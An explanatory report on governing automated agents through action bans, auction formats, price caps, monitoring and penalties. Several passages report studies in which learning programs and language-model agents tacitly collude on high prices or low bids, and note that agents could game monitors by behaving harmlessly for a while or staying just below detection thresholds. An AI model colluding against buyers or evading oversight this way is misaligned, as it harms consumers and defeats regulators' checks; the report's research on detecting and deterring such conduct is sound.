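Oesterle and Sharon require the same ban for all players. If the designer could restrict each player separately, it could leave each one a single action and dictate the outcome. In the Braess matrix, if one player is allowed only action a, the other chooses b. The total payoff is then 5, more than the 4 under the common ban, but one player gets all of it.

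Individual rules can be fair over time. If a coin flip before each round decides which player is limited to a, each player gets 5 half the time and 0 otherwise. That averages 2.5, which is more than the 2 each gets under the common ban.

Some problems can't be solved without different rules for different agents. In the crossing game, forbidding both cars to go leaves them waiting forever, and forbidding both to wait makes them crash. A traffic light works because it forbids only one car to go at a time and alternates between them. Oesterle and Sharon acknowledge that restricting all players in the same way is unlikely to be enough when they need to choose different actions.

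Uniform rules can also have unequal effects. A ban on vehicles over three metres tall applies to everyone but restricts only lorries and buses. Even so, a uniform ban is easier to defend than a list of restrictions for named companies, and a designer can apply it without identifying individual agents.

### Rules that change with the situation

Whether a ban helps can depend on the time of day. If only 40 cars use the roads in the earlier example, the trip takes 40 minutes with the link open and 65 with it closed. The link makes trips longer only when more than 73 cars use the roads. An authority that can count cars should therefore close the link at rush hour and open it at night.

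Pernpeintner (2021), in *Toward a Self-Learning Governance Loop for Competitive Multi-Attribute MAS*, describes a system that learns such rules by watching what agents do. The test was a simulated smart home where several agents controlled the window, blinds, heating, light and alarm. The system's goal was to keep the heating off while the window was open. In each situation, it worked as follows:

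1. It counted how often each agent had taken each action in that situation before.
2. It used these counts to estimate the probability of every combination of actions, and so the risk that the window would be open with the heating on.
3. If the total risk was above a set limit, it forbade the individual action that contributed most to the risk, and repeated this until the risk was low enough.

The system needs no information about what the agents want. On average over ten runs, it reduced violations to well below the 25% expected by chance, and it needed fewer bans as it gathered more observations. Pernpeintner also proves that removing any ban from the final list would exceed the limit.

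The method doesn't suit large groups, because the number of combinations of actions multiplies with every added agent. If each agent has six possible actions, ten agents require about three million times as much calculation as three in the worst case. The simulated agents also followed fixed habits, whereas a strategic agent could behave harmlessly for a while to keep an action off the list, then use that action when it mattered.

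*Self-Learning Restriction-Based Governance of Multi-Agent Systems* (Oesterle, 2024) extends this approach to agents that learn. These agents change their behaviour as the rules change, so a rule based on earlier observations may no longer fit. Oesterle doesn't expect an efficient solution to the general problem and develops methods for special cases instead. In tests, changing restrictions raised total payoffs substantially compared with no restrictions. The restrictions also avoided a weakness of rewards, which require the designer to compare gains between agents that may value the same payment very differently.

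### How often removing options helps

Oesterle and Sharon cite mathematical work that often finds effects similar to Braess's paradox in randomly generated road networks. But the gains from restricting actions can be modest. In their continuous version of the paradox, where each player divides its traffic between routes, the best restriction never raises the total payoff by more than about 6%. No restriction helps when the link is either very unattractive or very attractive.

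An informal simulation of small games with random payoffs gives a rough idea of what happens when a ban isn't carefully chosen. It removed one option from one player and compared average payoffs across all equilibria before and after. That player typically gained in less than a third of games, while the other gained in about half. Real markets and junctions don't have random payoffs, and a designer would choose which option to remove, so these figures are little help in predicting the effect of any particular ban.

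There is reason for caution about who proposes a limit on agents' actions. A delivery company that asks a city to ban rival robots from the pavement will often benefit whether or not the ban helps anyone else. The city should calculate the effect on rivals and pedestrians before it agrees.

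## Market rules for automated bidders

A market operator can often prevent harmful outcomes without forbidding anything, because it already decides how bids turn into prices. An operator that auctions advertising space, for example, chooses what the winner pays, what bidders learn afterwards, how finely they can adjust their bids and when they can submit them. It can also set a minimum or maximum price.

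Two auction formats are common, and in both the highest bidder wins. The winner pays its own bid in a first-price auction and the second-highest bid in a second-price auction. When one item is for sale, the second-price payment is the VCG payment, so a bidder does best to bid what the item is worth to it.

### Two bidders who share the wins

Suppose two programs repeatedly bid in the same auctions for the same kind of item, which is worth 1 to each of them. If they compete, both bid close to 1 and the seller collects almost the full value.

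They could instead both bid close to 0 and let a random tie-break pick the winner, so that each expects to gain 1/2 per auction. A bidder that raises its bid slightly gains 1 now, but nothing more if the other responds by bidding close to 1 from then on. Sharing the wins is worth at least as much as deviating when the discount factor δ, the weight a bidder gives to the next auction compared with the current one, is 1/2 or more. The threshold was the same for the two pricing programs, which faced the same trade-off when either could undercut the $10 price. It applies in both auction formats because a bidder that deviates pays almost nothing in either.

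The bidders could also take turns winning. A bidder whose turn it is to lose gets 0 now, 1 in the next auction, 0 in the one after that, and so on, which is worth δ/(1 − δ²). In a first-price auction, the designated winner bids close to 0, so the other can take the item and gain 1. Waiting is worth at least as much only if

δ / (1 − δ²) ≥ 1, so δ must be at least 0.62.

In a second-price auction, the designated winner can bid 1 and still pay almost nothing, because the loser's bid sets the price. The loser could win only by bidding at least 1 and paying 1, so it has no incentive to try, however little weight it places on future profits.

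Taking turns also requires less information, since each bidder only needs to know who won. Bidders that agree to tie must see each other's bids to enforce the agreement, because otherwise a bidder that loses can't tell whether it was unlucky or another bidder broke the agreement.

Automated bidders can easily be patient enough to sustain collusion. An advertiser that values tomorrow's profit at 90% of today's and enters 1,000 auctions a day has a discount factor of 0.9999 per auction. Differences in patience between bidders may help the seller. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2025) finds that collusion in a model of repeated pricing is harder to sustain when one agent is less patient than the other.

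### Learning bidders in each format

In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) found second-price auctions less vulnerable, the opposite of what this reasoning suggests. They simulated bidders that use Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error. Each bidder estimates the long-run profit from every possible bid. It usually submits the bid with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random, then updates the estimate for the bid it used. It keeps no other record of past auctions, so it can't follow a plan such as taking turns.

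Two bidding programs competed for an item worth 1, choosing bids from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. After up to a million auctions in each of 1,000 runs, the seller's revenue averaged 0.95 per auction in the second-price format and 0.24 in the first-price format.

The difference comes from what happens after one bidder outbids the other. Suppose both bid 0.30 in a first-price auction, so that each earns an average of 0.35. One then discovers that bidding 0.35 wins every time and earns 0.65. The other keeps losing, tries other bids and eventually settles on 0.35 too. Now each earns an average of only 0.325, but their estimates of what a bid of 0.30 would earn still reflect the higher earnings from before. Both drift back to 0.30, and the cycle starts again.

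In a second-price auction, a bidder that beats a rival's bid of 0.30 pays 0.30 whether it bids 0.35 or 0.95, so it has no reason to lower a high bid. The rival then has to match a much higher bid, and over time both bid 0.95.

Banchio and Skrzypacz tested other explanations, including that second-price auctions are easier to learn because one strategy is always best. When the winner paid a mixture of the two bids, no strategy was always best, but the bidders still competed as long as the price depended mostly on the losing bid. The pattern also held when the bidders could experiment only with neighbouring bids. When the programs began with a bias towards bidding 0.40 and experimented enough, they returned to high bids only in the second-price auction. An artificial push towards lower bids reduced bids in the second-price auction too, as their original explanation predicts.

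The result depends on which learning programs the bidders use. Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2024), in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, reproduced it but found that it did not hold under different settings of the same algorithm. When a Q-learning bidder faced another common type of learning program, they saw no collusion. Advertisers use a variety of software, so the figure of 0.24 shows how bad the outcome can get but is a poor forecast of what a real exchange would earn.

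### Bidders that manage a budget

Unlike these learners, much advertising software does budget pacing, which means adjusting its bids to spread an advertiser's daily budget over the day. One common method divides the value of each advertising slot by a number μ to get the bid. If a payment exceeds the target, μ rises and later bids fall. With 1,000 auctions a day and a typical step size, paying $2 more than the target lowers the next bid for a similar slot by about 6%.

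*Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat, 2026) compares the two kinds of software in six sets of simulations. LinUCB and Thompson sampling are learning methods that use what the bidder knows about the item to predict the profit from each bid. The controller in the last row raises or lowers bids according to how far spending has strayed from the plan.

| Bidding software | Revenue in first-price auctions, relative to second-price | Strongest influence on revenue |
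|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, item always worth 1 | +0.8% (not statistically significant) | Number of bidders |
| Q-learning, varying values | −11.0% | Number of bidders |
| LinUCB | −19.0% | Number of bidders |
| Thompson sampling | −8.7% | Number of bidders |
| Pacing with μ | +9.0% | Size of budgets |
| Pacing with a controller | +28.7% | Size of budgets |

The auction format affects revenue less than the amount of competition does. In the four sets with learning bidders, going from two bidders to four raised revenue by 21% to 57% of its average. For pacing bidders, increasing each budget from a quarter of the expected value of all the slots to the full value raised revenue by 94% of its average with the first pacing method and by 72% with the controller.

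Rawat doesn't explain why the better format reverses. A likely reason is that a pacing program is designed to spend its budget, and each win in a first-price auction uses more of it. The controller results fit this explanation. Rawat estimates that the first-price format brought in about 1,700 more per 1,000 auctions when budgets were generous, but only about 130 more when they were tight and bidders would have spent most of the money anyway.

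A seller who sees low bids can therefore choose the wrong remedy. Suppose an exchange running first-price auctions notices that advertisers bid far below what slots are worth to them, and blames tacit collusion. Switching to second-price auctions might help if the bidders are learning programs. If they are pacing their budgets, the switch would cut revenue by 8% to 22%, judging by Rawat's figures. The exchange can check by giving a few advertisers a temporary budget credit. If they then bid more for the same slots, their budgets were limiting their bids.

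Simulations disagree about how much auction format matters when bidders use Q-learning. Rawat found almost no difference between formats in the simple setting where Banchio and Skrzypacz found a huge one, perhaps because Rawat averaged over many settings and had bidders experiment much more at the start. Rawat also writes that extra bidders narrow the gap between formats, but the reported coefficients for that setting imply that the gap reversed, with first-price auctions earning about 0.06 more per item with two bidders and about 0.05 less with four.

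### Other reasons for low bids

Even without collusion or tight budgets, bidders may aim for something other than profit. Agencies that bid for advertisers often try to maximise return on investment, which is profit divided by the price paid. Suppose an item is worth 1 to a bidder and two rivals each bid a random amount between 0 and 1, so that a bid of b wins with probability b². In a first-price auction, a bidder that maximises profit chooses b to maximise b²(1 − b) and bids 2/3. A bidder that maximises return on investment maximises b²(1 − b)/b, which is b(1 − b), and bids only 1/2. Bichler and colleagues find that when such bidders face little competition, sellers earn more from second-price auctions than from first-price auctions, even in equilibrium.

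Correlated bids are harder to notice. Suppose two bidders each bid 0.4 half the time and 0.8 the other half. If they choose independently, the higher bid averages 0.7. If they run on the same model and always choose alike, it averages 0.6, so the seller in a first-price auction loses an average of 0.1 per item, even though each bidder still makes each bid equally often. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) shows that tests comparing each bidder's prices with a competitive benchmark miss this loss, and reports the same behaviour in real language-model agents. To detect it, an operator would have to compare the bidders with each other.

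### How much value automated bidding can waste

Revenue measures the seller's gain, but an operator may also care whether slots go to the advertisers that value them most. Researchers usually measure this by liquid welfare, which counts the value each advertiser wins only up to its budget. An advertiser with a $10 budget that wins slots worth $30 adds $10 to liquid welfare. For welfare, the price of anarchy is the best possible liquid welfare divided by the liquid welfare in the worst equilibrium, so a ratio of 2 means that the worst equilibrium achieves half of the best possible welfare.

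The payment rule can reduce the total value advertisers get from the slots. Suppose advertisers A and B each want to win as much value as possible without paying more in total than that value. Slot X is worth 1 to A and nothing to B. Slot Y is worth 1 to B and almost nothing to A. In a second-price auction, A wins X for free because B doesn't bid for it. A can then afford to pay 1 for Y and outbid B, who can't pay more than 1. A gets both slots, and the total value is about 1 instead of 2.

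In a first-price auction, A would have to pay its own bid for X too. If its software scales all its bids by the same factor, A can't bid enough for Y without overpaying for X, so B gets Y. If the software can scale each bid separately, A can bid almost nothing for X and again spend the savings on Y.

Rawat's review of earlier theory lists guarantees of this kind:

- For first-price auctions in which every bidder limits its payments relative to value and none has a budget, the price of anarchy is 1. When some bidders maximise profit instead, the guarantee falls to about 46% of the best possible value.
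- For second-price auctions with budgets, the price of anarchy can be as high as 2.
- When bidders with budgets learn over a sequence of first-price auctions, and do about as well as the best fixed strategy in hindsight, they achieve at least 41% of the best liquid welfare. In second-price auctions, the loss can be arbitrarily large.

These are worst cases, and in Rawat's own simulations of budget pacing, the measured ratio stayed well below 2 in both formats. With the controller, first-price auctions earned much more but had a slightly worse ratio, so the best format for the seller may be slightly wasteful for advertisers.

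### What bidders see afterwards

When Google moved its Ad Manager auctions from second-price to first-price in 2019, it also began telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won. Banchio and Skrzypacz simulated the effect of this information on their Q-learning bidders. Given its rival's bid, a bidder can calculate what every other bid would have earned and update all its estimates at once. After both bidders have moved from 0.30 to 0.35, each calculates that 0.30 would now earn nothing, so neither returns to it. In 500 runs, bids rose close to the competitive level.

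Other bidders may use the information differently. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, gave it to pairs of bidders running on GPT-4, in 24 runs of 300 first-price auctions each. Every prompt included an instruction to maximise long-run profit. Half also included a reminder that lower bids mean lower payments, and the other half a reminder that higher bids win more often. Each bidder's profit averaged 11.5% of the item's value with the first reminder and 0.6% with the second. The seller therefore received about 77% of the value in the first case and 99% in the second, although the auction rules were identical.

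The auction tests date from March 2024 and used a model that is now obsolete. Fish and colleagues later repeated their pricing experiment, but not the auction tests, with the newer GPT-5.2, and profits were still roughly halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels. Their pricing work also suggests that an agent's reasoning about price wars helps keep prices high. When they restarted a simulation and replaced an agent's written reasoning with a warning about price wars, the agent charged substantially more.

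Disclosure can also backfire. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that bidders may switch to software that remembers recent bids and can therefore take turns or punish deviations. Rawat found that Q-learning bidders that took the previous winning bid into account raised revenue by about 4% when the item was always worth 1, but lowered it by about 22% when values varied. Collusion may not explain the drop, since bidders with more situations to tell apart also learn more slowly.

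Even the benefit of learning in hindsight is uncertain. Rawat's results imply that first-price auctions earned about 4% less revenue when bidders updated all their estimates at once than when they updated one at a time. An operator should therefore try disclosure in some of its auctions before adopting it in all of them. It should also withhold information bidders don't need, such as the names of the rivals behind each bid.

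### Bid increments

Coarse steps between permitted bids can hold prices down even in a single auction. Suppose two bidders value an item at 1, bids must be multiples of d, and both bid b in a first-price auction. Each expects (1 − b)/2. Raising the bid by one step wins for certain but earns only 1 − b − d, so neither gains by doing so if

1 − b ≤ 2d.

With bid steps of 0.10, it is an equilibrium for both bidders to bid 0.80, and the seller loses 0.20. With steps of 0.01, the seller loses at most 0.02. Banchio and Skrzypacz's bidders used steps of 0.05, which explains why they stopped at 0.90 when they could see the winning bid.

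Coarse bid steps also make it easier for bidders to keep bids very low in repeated first-price auctions, because outbidding a rival costs more. With 19 bid levels, as in Banchio and Skrzypacz's simulations, two bidders can share the wins at the lowest bid if their discount factor is at least 0.49. With four levels, the minimum falls to 0.40.

Finer steps may make collusion easier. Rawat cites a study of pricing programs in which they did, because sellers could retaliate with small price changes. But in Rawat's own auctions, the number of bid levels made little difference. Small steps are therefore a sensible default, but a seller shouldn't expect them to end bid suppression.

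### Timing and batch auctions

Holding auctions less often makes bidders give less weight to the next one. The advertiser that values tomorrow at 90% of today has a discount factor of 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, between weekly auctions, which is just too low for bidders to keep sharing the wins. A seller of long-term contracts could therefore discourage sharing by combining many small sales into a few large ones. A website can't do this because it has to fill each advertising slot while the page loads.

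Timing causes a different problem in finance, where most stock exchanges trade continuously and process messages one at a time in order of arrival. Suppose a dealer offers 1,000 shares at $10.01, and news raises their value to $10.05. The dealer tries to withdraw the offer while ten fast traders try to accept it. One of the traders will probably reach the exchange first and gain $40 at the dealer's expense. Dealers cover such losses by charging all their customers more, and traders spend heavily on speed. One company spent about $300 million on a cable between Chicago and the New York area that cut the round trip for messages from 16 milliseconds to 13.

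Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim describe this race in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015) and propose frequent batch auctions to end it. The exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second, then match them all at a single price where supply meets demand. The dealer would usually have time to withdraw the old offer. If the dealer didn't, the ten traders would have to outbid each other, which would push the price towards $10.05. Being a ten-thousandth of a second faster than the dealer would help a trader only if the news arrived in the last ten-thousandth of a second of the interval, about one time in a thousand.

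There is stronger evidence that these races are harmful than that batching would fix them. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill found about one race per minute in the shares of each large company on the London Stock Exchange, accounting for around a fifth of trading volume. They estimated that eliminating the races would reduce the market's cost of liquidity by 17%. That estimate doesn't include any side effects of batching.

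Batching makes traders wait for each batch without knowing what price they will get, and they may move to a rival exchange that still trades continuously. Taiwan's stock exchange, which used to match orders every five seconds, switched to continuous trading in March 2020. Batching also does little against tacit collusion, because traders that meet ten times a second still value profits from the next batch almost as much as profits from the current one.

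### Reserve prices

A reserve price is the lowest bid the seller will accept. If the seller knows that an item is worth 1 to both bidders, a reserve of 0.95 prevents low bids. Usually the seller doesn't know the bidders' values, and a reserve that is too high leaves items unsold.

Attracting one more bidder can raise a seller's revenue more than setting the best reserve price. If two bidders' values are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a second-price auction without a reserve earns an average of 1/3. The best reserve, 1/2, raises average revenue to 5/12 but leaves a quarter of the items unsold. Adding a third such bidder, with no reserve, would raise it to 1/2 and sell every item.

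A low reserve price doesn't make learning bidders compete. In Banchio and Skrzypacz's first-price auction, a reserve of 0.20 removed the lowest bids, but the programs still settled on bids well below the competitive level. Adding a third bid drawn at random between 0 and 1 worked better. Most bids ended up at 0.60 or 0.65, above the 0.50 that would have been most profitable for the bidders.

Bidders could not tell a secret random reserve from that third bid. If they again bid 0.60, the seller would earn an average of 0.36 per item, more than the 0.24 without a reserve, but would leave 40% of the items unsold.

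In Rawat's simulations, the right reserve price depended heavily on the market. Raising the reserve from 0 to 0.5 increased revenue by about 6% when Q-learning bidders always valued the item at 1, but raising it from 0 to 0.3 reduced revenue by about 19% when bidders used Thompson sampling and their values varied.

### Offer caps in electricity markets

A cap on buyers' bids usually helps the buyers at the seller's expense. If two bidders want an item worth 1 and neither may bid more than 0.5, both will bid 0.5 and split the wins, much as an output cap helped two sellers act like a cartel. Caps are more useful where the bidders are sellers, as in wholesale electricity markets. There, power plants offer electricity at stated prices, and the grid operator accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough. In many markets, every accepted plant in an area receives the same price, set by the most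 expensive offer needed.

Suppose a city needs 900 megawatts from local suppliers because the power lines into it are full. Four suppliers, with capacities of 400, 300, 300 and 200 megawatts, can produce power at $40 per megawatt-hour. The three smaller suppliers can provide only 800 megawatts between them, so the operator must buy at least 100 from the largest, whatever it charges. If offers may go up to $1,000, the largest supplier can offer at that price, sell 100 megawatts and make a profit of $96,000 an hour. The other suppliers receive $1,000 too, so the city pays $900,000 an hour instead of $36,000.

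A general cap limits the damage from this. American federal rules, for example, limit ordinary offers in the markets they cover to $1,000, or to a plant's verified costs if those are higher. A more selective rule, the market-power test, identifies suppliers the grid can't do without and replaces their offers with estimates of their costs, which here would bring the price back to $40.

PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, checks whether the other suppliers could meet demand without a given supplier and its two largest rivals. In the example, all four suppliers fail this test, although the city could do without any one of the smaller three. The stricter test is useful against tacit collusion, because a few suppliers that are individually dispensable can still raise prices together. New York's operator first checks whether an offer is far above the plant's usual level,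 then whether it would noticeably raise the market price, and steps in only if both are true.

Learning bidders make such tests more important. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) simulated power companies that use learning programs to bid. The programs kept prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, particularly when power lines were full. The study leaves remedies to future work, so it doesn't show whether caps or market-power tests would prevent this.

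Experience with human traders shows that markets need price limits and that traders can get around them. In *Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market* (2002), Severin Borenstein, James Bushnell and Frank Wolak estimate that market power caused 59% of the increase in the state's spending on wholesale power between the summers of 1999 and 2000. California's grid operator lowered its price cap from $750 to $250 during the summer of 2000, but suppliers could sell to neighbouring states that had no such cap. Prices fell after federal regulators extended price limits across the western states in June 2001, though conservation, cheaper gas and new long-term contracts also contributed.

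A price cap can give sellers a price to coordinate on. Christopher Knittel and Victor Stango found evidence of this among American credit card companies in *Price Ceilings as Focal Points for Tacit Collusion* (2003). In some states, the legal limit on interest rates was above the competitive level, and companies charged the limit. Pricing programs could do the same if they learn that rivals rarely undercut the cap.

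A cap that is too low also discourages companies from building plants for rare peaks in demand. A plant that runs only 20 hours a year and has annual fixed costs of $100,000 per megawatt must earn $5,000 per megawatt-hour above its fuel costs to break even. Some operators therefore combine low caps with separate payments for keeping capacity available. Texas relied on high prices instead and allowed offers of up to $9,000. During a winter storm in February 2021, prices stayed at that level for days and left some power retailers unable to pay their bills. Texas regulators then lowered the cap to $5,000.

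## Monitoring, penalties and law

A grid operator can enforce an offer cap by rejecting every offer above it. It can't reject collusive offers in the same way, because a high offer may come from a plant with high costs. To enforce a rule against collusion, it has to gather evidence over many auctions and penalise companies afterwards.

### Hard limits and penalties

*Institutional AI* calls these two approaches by their established names, regimentation and enforcement. Regimentation makes it impossible to break a rule, as when a platform rejects any write with an out-of-date lock number. Enforcement means monitoring agents and penalising those that break a rule, as with speed cameras.

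A hard limit prevents even the first breach, and it works on agents that don't respond to penalties. But the system has to detect a breach before the action takes effect. This is possible when a platform only has to compare two lock numbers, which it can do instantly, but a single price isn't enough to show whether two sellers are colluding. Mistakes are also harder to correct than with penalties. A device that limits every vehicle to 50 kilometres per hour would slow down an ambulance too, whereas with a speed camera the ambulance can speed and have the fine cancelled later.

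Designers can sometimes replace a rule that is difficult to monitor with a hard limit on something simpler. For example, proving that landlords used software to coordinate their rents is difficult, but denying the software access to rivals' confidential data prevents it from using that data to coordinate rents.

### How large a penalty must be

An agent that cares only about money will obey a rule if the expected penalty is at least as large as the gain from breaking it:

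pS ≥ G,

where p is the chance of detection, S the penalty and G the gain. Suppose each of the two pricing programs from the earlier example earns $200 a day more by keeping its price at $10 than by charging $6. Over a 30-day month, the gain is $6,000. If a monitor catches a colluding seller in half of all months, the fine must be at least $12,000.

False accusations raise the necessary fine. If f is the chance that the monitor fines an honest seller, obeying the rule reduces a seller's expected fines by only (p − f)S, so the condition becomes

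(p − f)S ≥ G.

If f is 10%, the fine must rise to $15,000. The table compares this monitor with one that requires stronger evidence, in a market where 10 of 100 sellers collude.

| | Sensitive monitor | Strict monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catching a colluder each month | 50% | 30% |
| Chance of fining an honest seller each month | 10% | 1% |
| Smallest fine that deters collusion | $15,000 | $20,690 |
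| Average monthly cost to an honest seller | $1,500 | $207 |
| Share of fines that hit honest sellers | 64% | 23% |

The strict monitor needs a larger fine but costs honest sellers much less. If either monitor deters all collusion, every fine it imposes will be a mistake, so sellers need a way to appeal. Larger fines can't always make up for poor detection, because a company can't pay more than it has. If the monitor is as likely to fine honest sellers as colluders, no fine will deter collusion.

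### Published rules with automatic fines

*Institutional AI*, published in January 2026, tested whether language-model agents respond to such penalties. In each run, two companies controlled by language models sold the same two products over many rounds. Each round, the companies chose how much of each product to make, up to 100 units in total per company, and their combined output determined the prices. The agents saw the last 30 rounds and could keep notes, but they couldn't send each other messages.

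The models were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each played against a copy of itself and against the other two, which gave six combinations. Every combination played 15 runs under each of three regimes, for a total of 90 runs per regime:

1. Ungoverned: the prompt told agents to maximise long-run profit and set no rules on competition.
2. Constitutional: the prompt also prohibited collusion, market division and restricting output, and warned that someone might be monitoring the agents. Disobedience had no consequences.
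3. Institutional: a published rulebook set out the penalties, and a program applied them automatically and logged every action.

The monitoring program used fixed formulas to detect companies that changed output in the same direction at once, kept their outputs almost equal to each other's, dominated a product, or specialised in one product. The first violation brought a warning. Further violations led to fines of 35%, 75% and then 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and persistent violations could lead to suspension for several rounds. Two rounds without a violation earned a credit that could lower a company's fine by one level. In each round, the agents received a notice of their status and how to improve it.

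The researchers sorted runs into tiers by comparing specialisation and concentration with their values in the Nash equilibrium. Specialisation is how unevenly a company divides its output between the products. Concentration is the sum of the companies' squared market shares, which is 0.5 for an equal split and 1 for a monopoly.

| Tier | Specialisation or concentration above equilibrium | Ungoverned | Constitutional | Institutional |
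|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, mild | Any smaller excess | 11.1% | 11.1% | 47.8% |
| 2, moderate | More than 25% or 15% | 17.8% | 20.0% | 27.8% |
| 3, strong | More than 75% or 50% | 21.1% | 24.4% | 18.9% |
| 4, severe | More than 150% or 80% | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mean tier | | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

Runs with high values on both measures could reach the top two tiers at somewhat lower thresholds. No run was in tier 0 (no evidence of collusion).

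The written prohibition had no reliable effect on the mean tier. It lowered the mean from 3.20 to 2.40 for Grok-4 Fast but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini. The enforced rules lowered the mean tier in all six combinations.

Although the agents had read the rules, the program sanctioned at least one company in 81 of the 90 runs. It issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. On average, the first sanction took effect around the fifth round.

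The fines were large compared with the possible gain. If each company became the only producer of the product it makes more cheaply, its profit could rise from about $1,444 a round to $1,800, a gain of $356. A first-level fine would take $630 of that $1,800. It would deter a company that expected to pay it at least 56% of the time, while the highest fine would deter a company that expected to pay it at least 20% of the time.

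### What the tiers leave out

The tiers measure how companies divide production, which is a poor indicator of what buyers pay. Each company can make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, and a product's price is $100 minus half its total output. In equilibrium, each company makes about 47 units of the product it makes for $40 and 27 of the other, and both products sell for $63.33.

In an earlier study that the experiment replicates, agents often settled on about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. Under the tier definitions, this is severe collusion. But it raises the total output of each product from 73 units to 85, so the price falls to $57.50. Buyers would be better off, and each company earns slightly less than in equilibrium.

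The profit figures raise a similar doubt. In equilibrium, the two companies would together earn about $2,889 a round. The ungoverned companies earned an average of $79,829 per run, which is less than 28 rounds of equilibrium profit. If runs lasted 50 rounds, as in the earlier study, the ungoverned companies earned little more than half of what they would have earned by competing.

The design also makes it easier for the enforced rules to succeed. The monitoring program tracked the same two measures that define the tiers, and its notices advised agents to diversify across products. An agent that followed this advice would reach a lower tier whether or not prices fell. The written prohibition also covered specialising, but it gave agents no feedback on their own behaviour. A fourth regime with the notices but no fines would have shown how much the fines contributed.

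The experiment is therefore good evidence that agents change their behavior when a rule comes with feedback and penalties, but weak evidence that buyers benefit. *Institutional AI* acknowledges that agents might learn to stay just below fixed thresholds and that markets with more than two companies need testing.

### Penalties that grow with the harm

In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) had pairs of agents running on DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices for 300 rounds, using prompts from Fish and colleagues' pricing experiment. Garra scored the average price in the last 50 rounds on an index that is 0 at the equilibrium price and 1 at the monopoly price.

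The index averaged 0.57 when the prompt told agents not to undermine profitability. Adding a warning that someone was monitoring the market lowered it to 0.24, and a financial penalty lowered it to 0.08. The penalty was the seller's accumulated overcharges multiplied by the chance of detection, which rose with the market price. The agents didn't know the formula and saw only their profits after the penalty. Garra found no clear sign in the agents' notes that they had noticed a regulator. A penalty may therefore work on such agents even if they don't know the rule, though a real authority would still have to publish its rules.

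Garra took the idea for the penalty from the economist Joseph Harrington, whose model of cartels distinguishes fixed fines from damages that grow with the overcharge. In that model, a fixed fine doesn't change the price a cartel eventually charges. Once sellers have decided to risk a fine of $1 million, lowering the price from $10 to $9 doesn't reduce the fine. If they must instead repay three times the overcharge, every dollar they take off the price reduces what they owe.

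The prompt had an even larger effect than the penalty. The index averaged −0.17 without regulation when the prompt included a reminder that lower prices usually sell more. Of the interventions, adding a third seller with random prices had the largest effect, but an authority can't easily do that in a real market. Each result comes from only seven runs with one model, so the ranking is tentative.

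### Requiring the largest companies to compete

Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, tested a rule governing how a few large companies compete. In their simulation, each company chose how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering its costs. In nine runs with two GPT-4 agents, average prices ranged from 110% to over 180% of the equilibrium price, and prices sometimes passed 200%. The abstract describes prices up to 200% above equilibrium, or triple the equilibrium price, but the results section describes a peak of about double.

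The high prices don't seem to result from GPT-4 being unable to find the equilibrium. It reached the equilibrium in all three runs against a program that always played the equilibrium strategy. It did the same against a program that played its best response, the choice that earns the most given rivals' output in the previous round.

Deshpande and Jacobson then simulated five companies with market shares of 35%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%. When language models ran all five, average prices were 12% to 32% above equilibrium. The four largest companies restricted their output, while the smallest produced more than its equilibrium amount and profited from the high price.

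Replacing the largest company's agent with a best-response program brought prices closer to equilibrium, and replacing the two largest brought them almost to equilibrium. The other agents also moved closer to their equilibrium output, probably because a company that always plays its best response never rewards restraint, so rivals gain less by holding back. Each version had only three runs, with a model that is now obsolete.

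A rival could take advantage of such a rule. In the earlier Cournot example, two sellers each produce 36 and earn 1,296 in equilibrium. If the law requires seller A to play its best response, seller B can produce 54, knowing that A will cut its output to 27. The price falls from 48 to 39, which helps buyers, but B's profit rises to 1,458 while A's falls to 729. Seller A could reasonably complain that it lost business to a competitor because of the law.

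The regulator would also need to know each company's costs and demand to check that its choices were best responses. Auditors try to estimate these from the company's own data.

### Auditing prices for regret

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* proposed such an audit in 2024, and Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, improved it. Both versions estimate a seller's calibrated regret, which is how much more it could have earned by consistently replacing each price it charged with another. In a simplified form, the regret over T rounds is

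R = max over σ of (1/T) Σ [uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)],

where pₜ is the price in round t, uₜ is the profit the seller would have made in that round at a given price, and σ is any rule for replacing prices, such as "charge $9.99 whenever you charged $10".

Suppose the two pricing programs sell an item that costs $6. Each earns $200 a day by charging $10 but could have earned $399 by charging $9.99. The audit measures regret, the profit that a colluding seller passes up by not cutting its price. Each program's regret is $199 a day, so both fail the audit.

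A weaker version of the test compares the seller's profit with what it would have earned by charging the best single price throughout. Hartline and colleagues construct a market in which two sellers both pass this test while pricing above the competitive level in a substantial share of rounds. They also note that two sellers can't both have zero calibrated regret while charging such prices. The authority has to audit both sellers, because one with low regret may be following a rival that deliberately keeps its price high.

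*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) recommends the same measure, partly because any seller can comply without its rivals' cooperation and because the authority doesn't need the seller's source code. The audit still has several weaknesses.

The result depends on the seller's costs. If the authority believes that the item costs $9.98, a price of $10 passes because undercutting would not raise the seller's profit. The seller earns $1 either way, from 50 sales at 2 cents each or 100 sales at 1 cent each. In simulations by Hartline and colleagues, learning programs that charged high prices passed when the authority allowed for a wide enough range of costs. The authority could investigate costs or require software vendors to log the cost figures that sellers enter.

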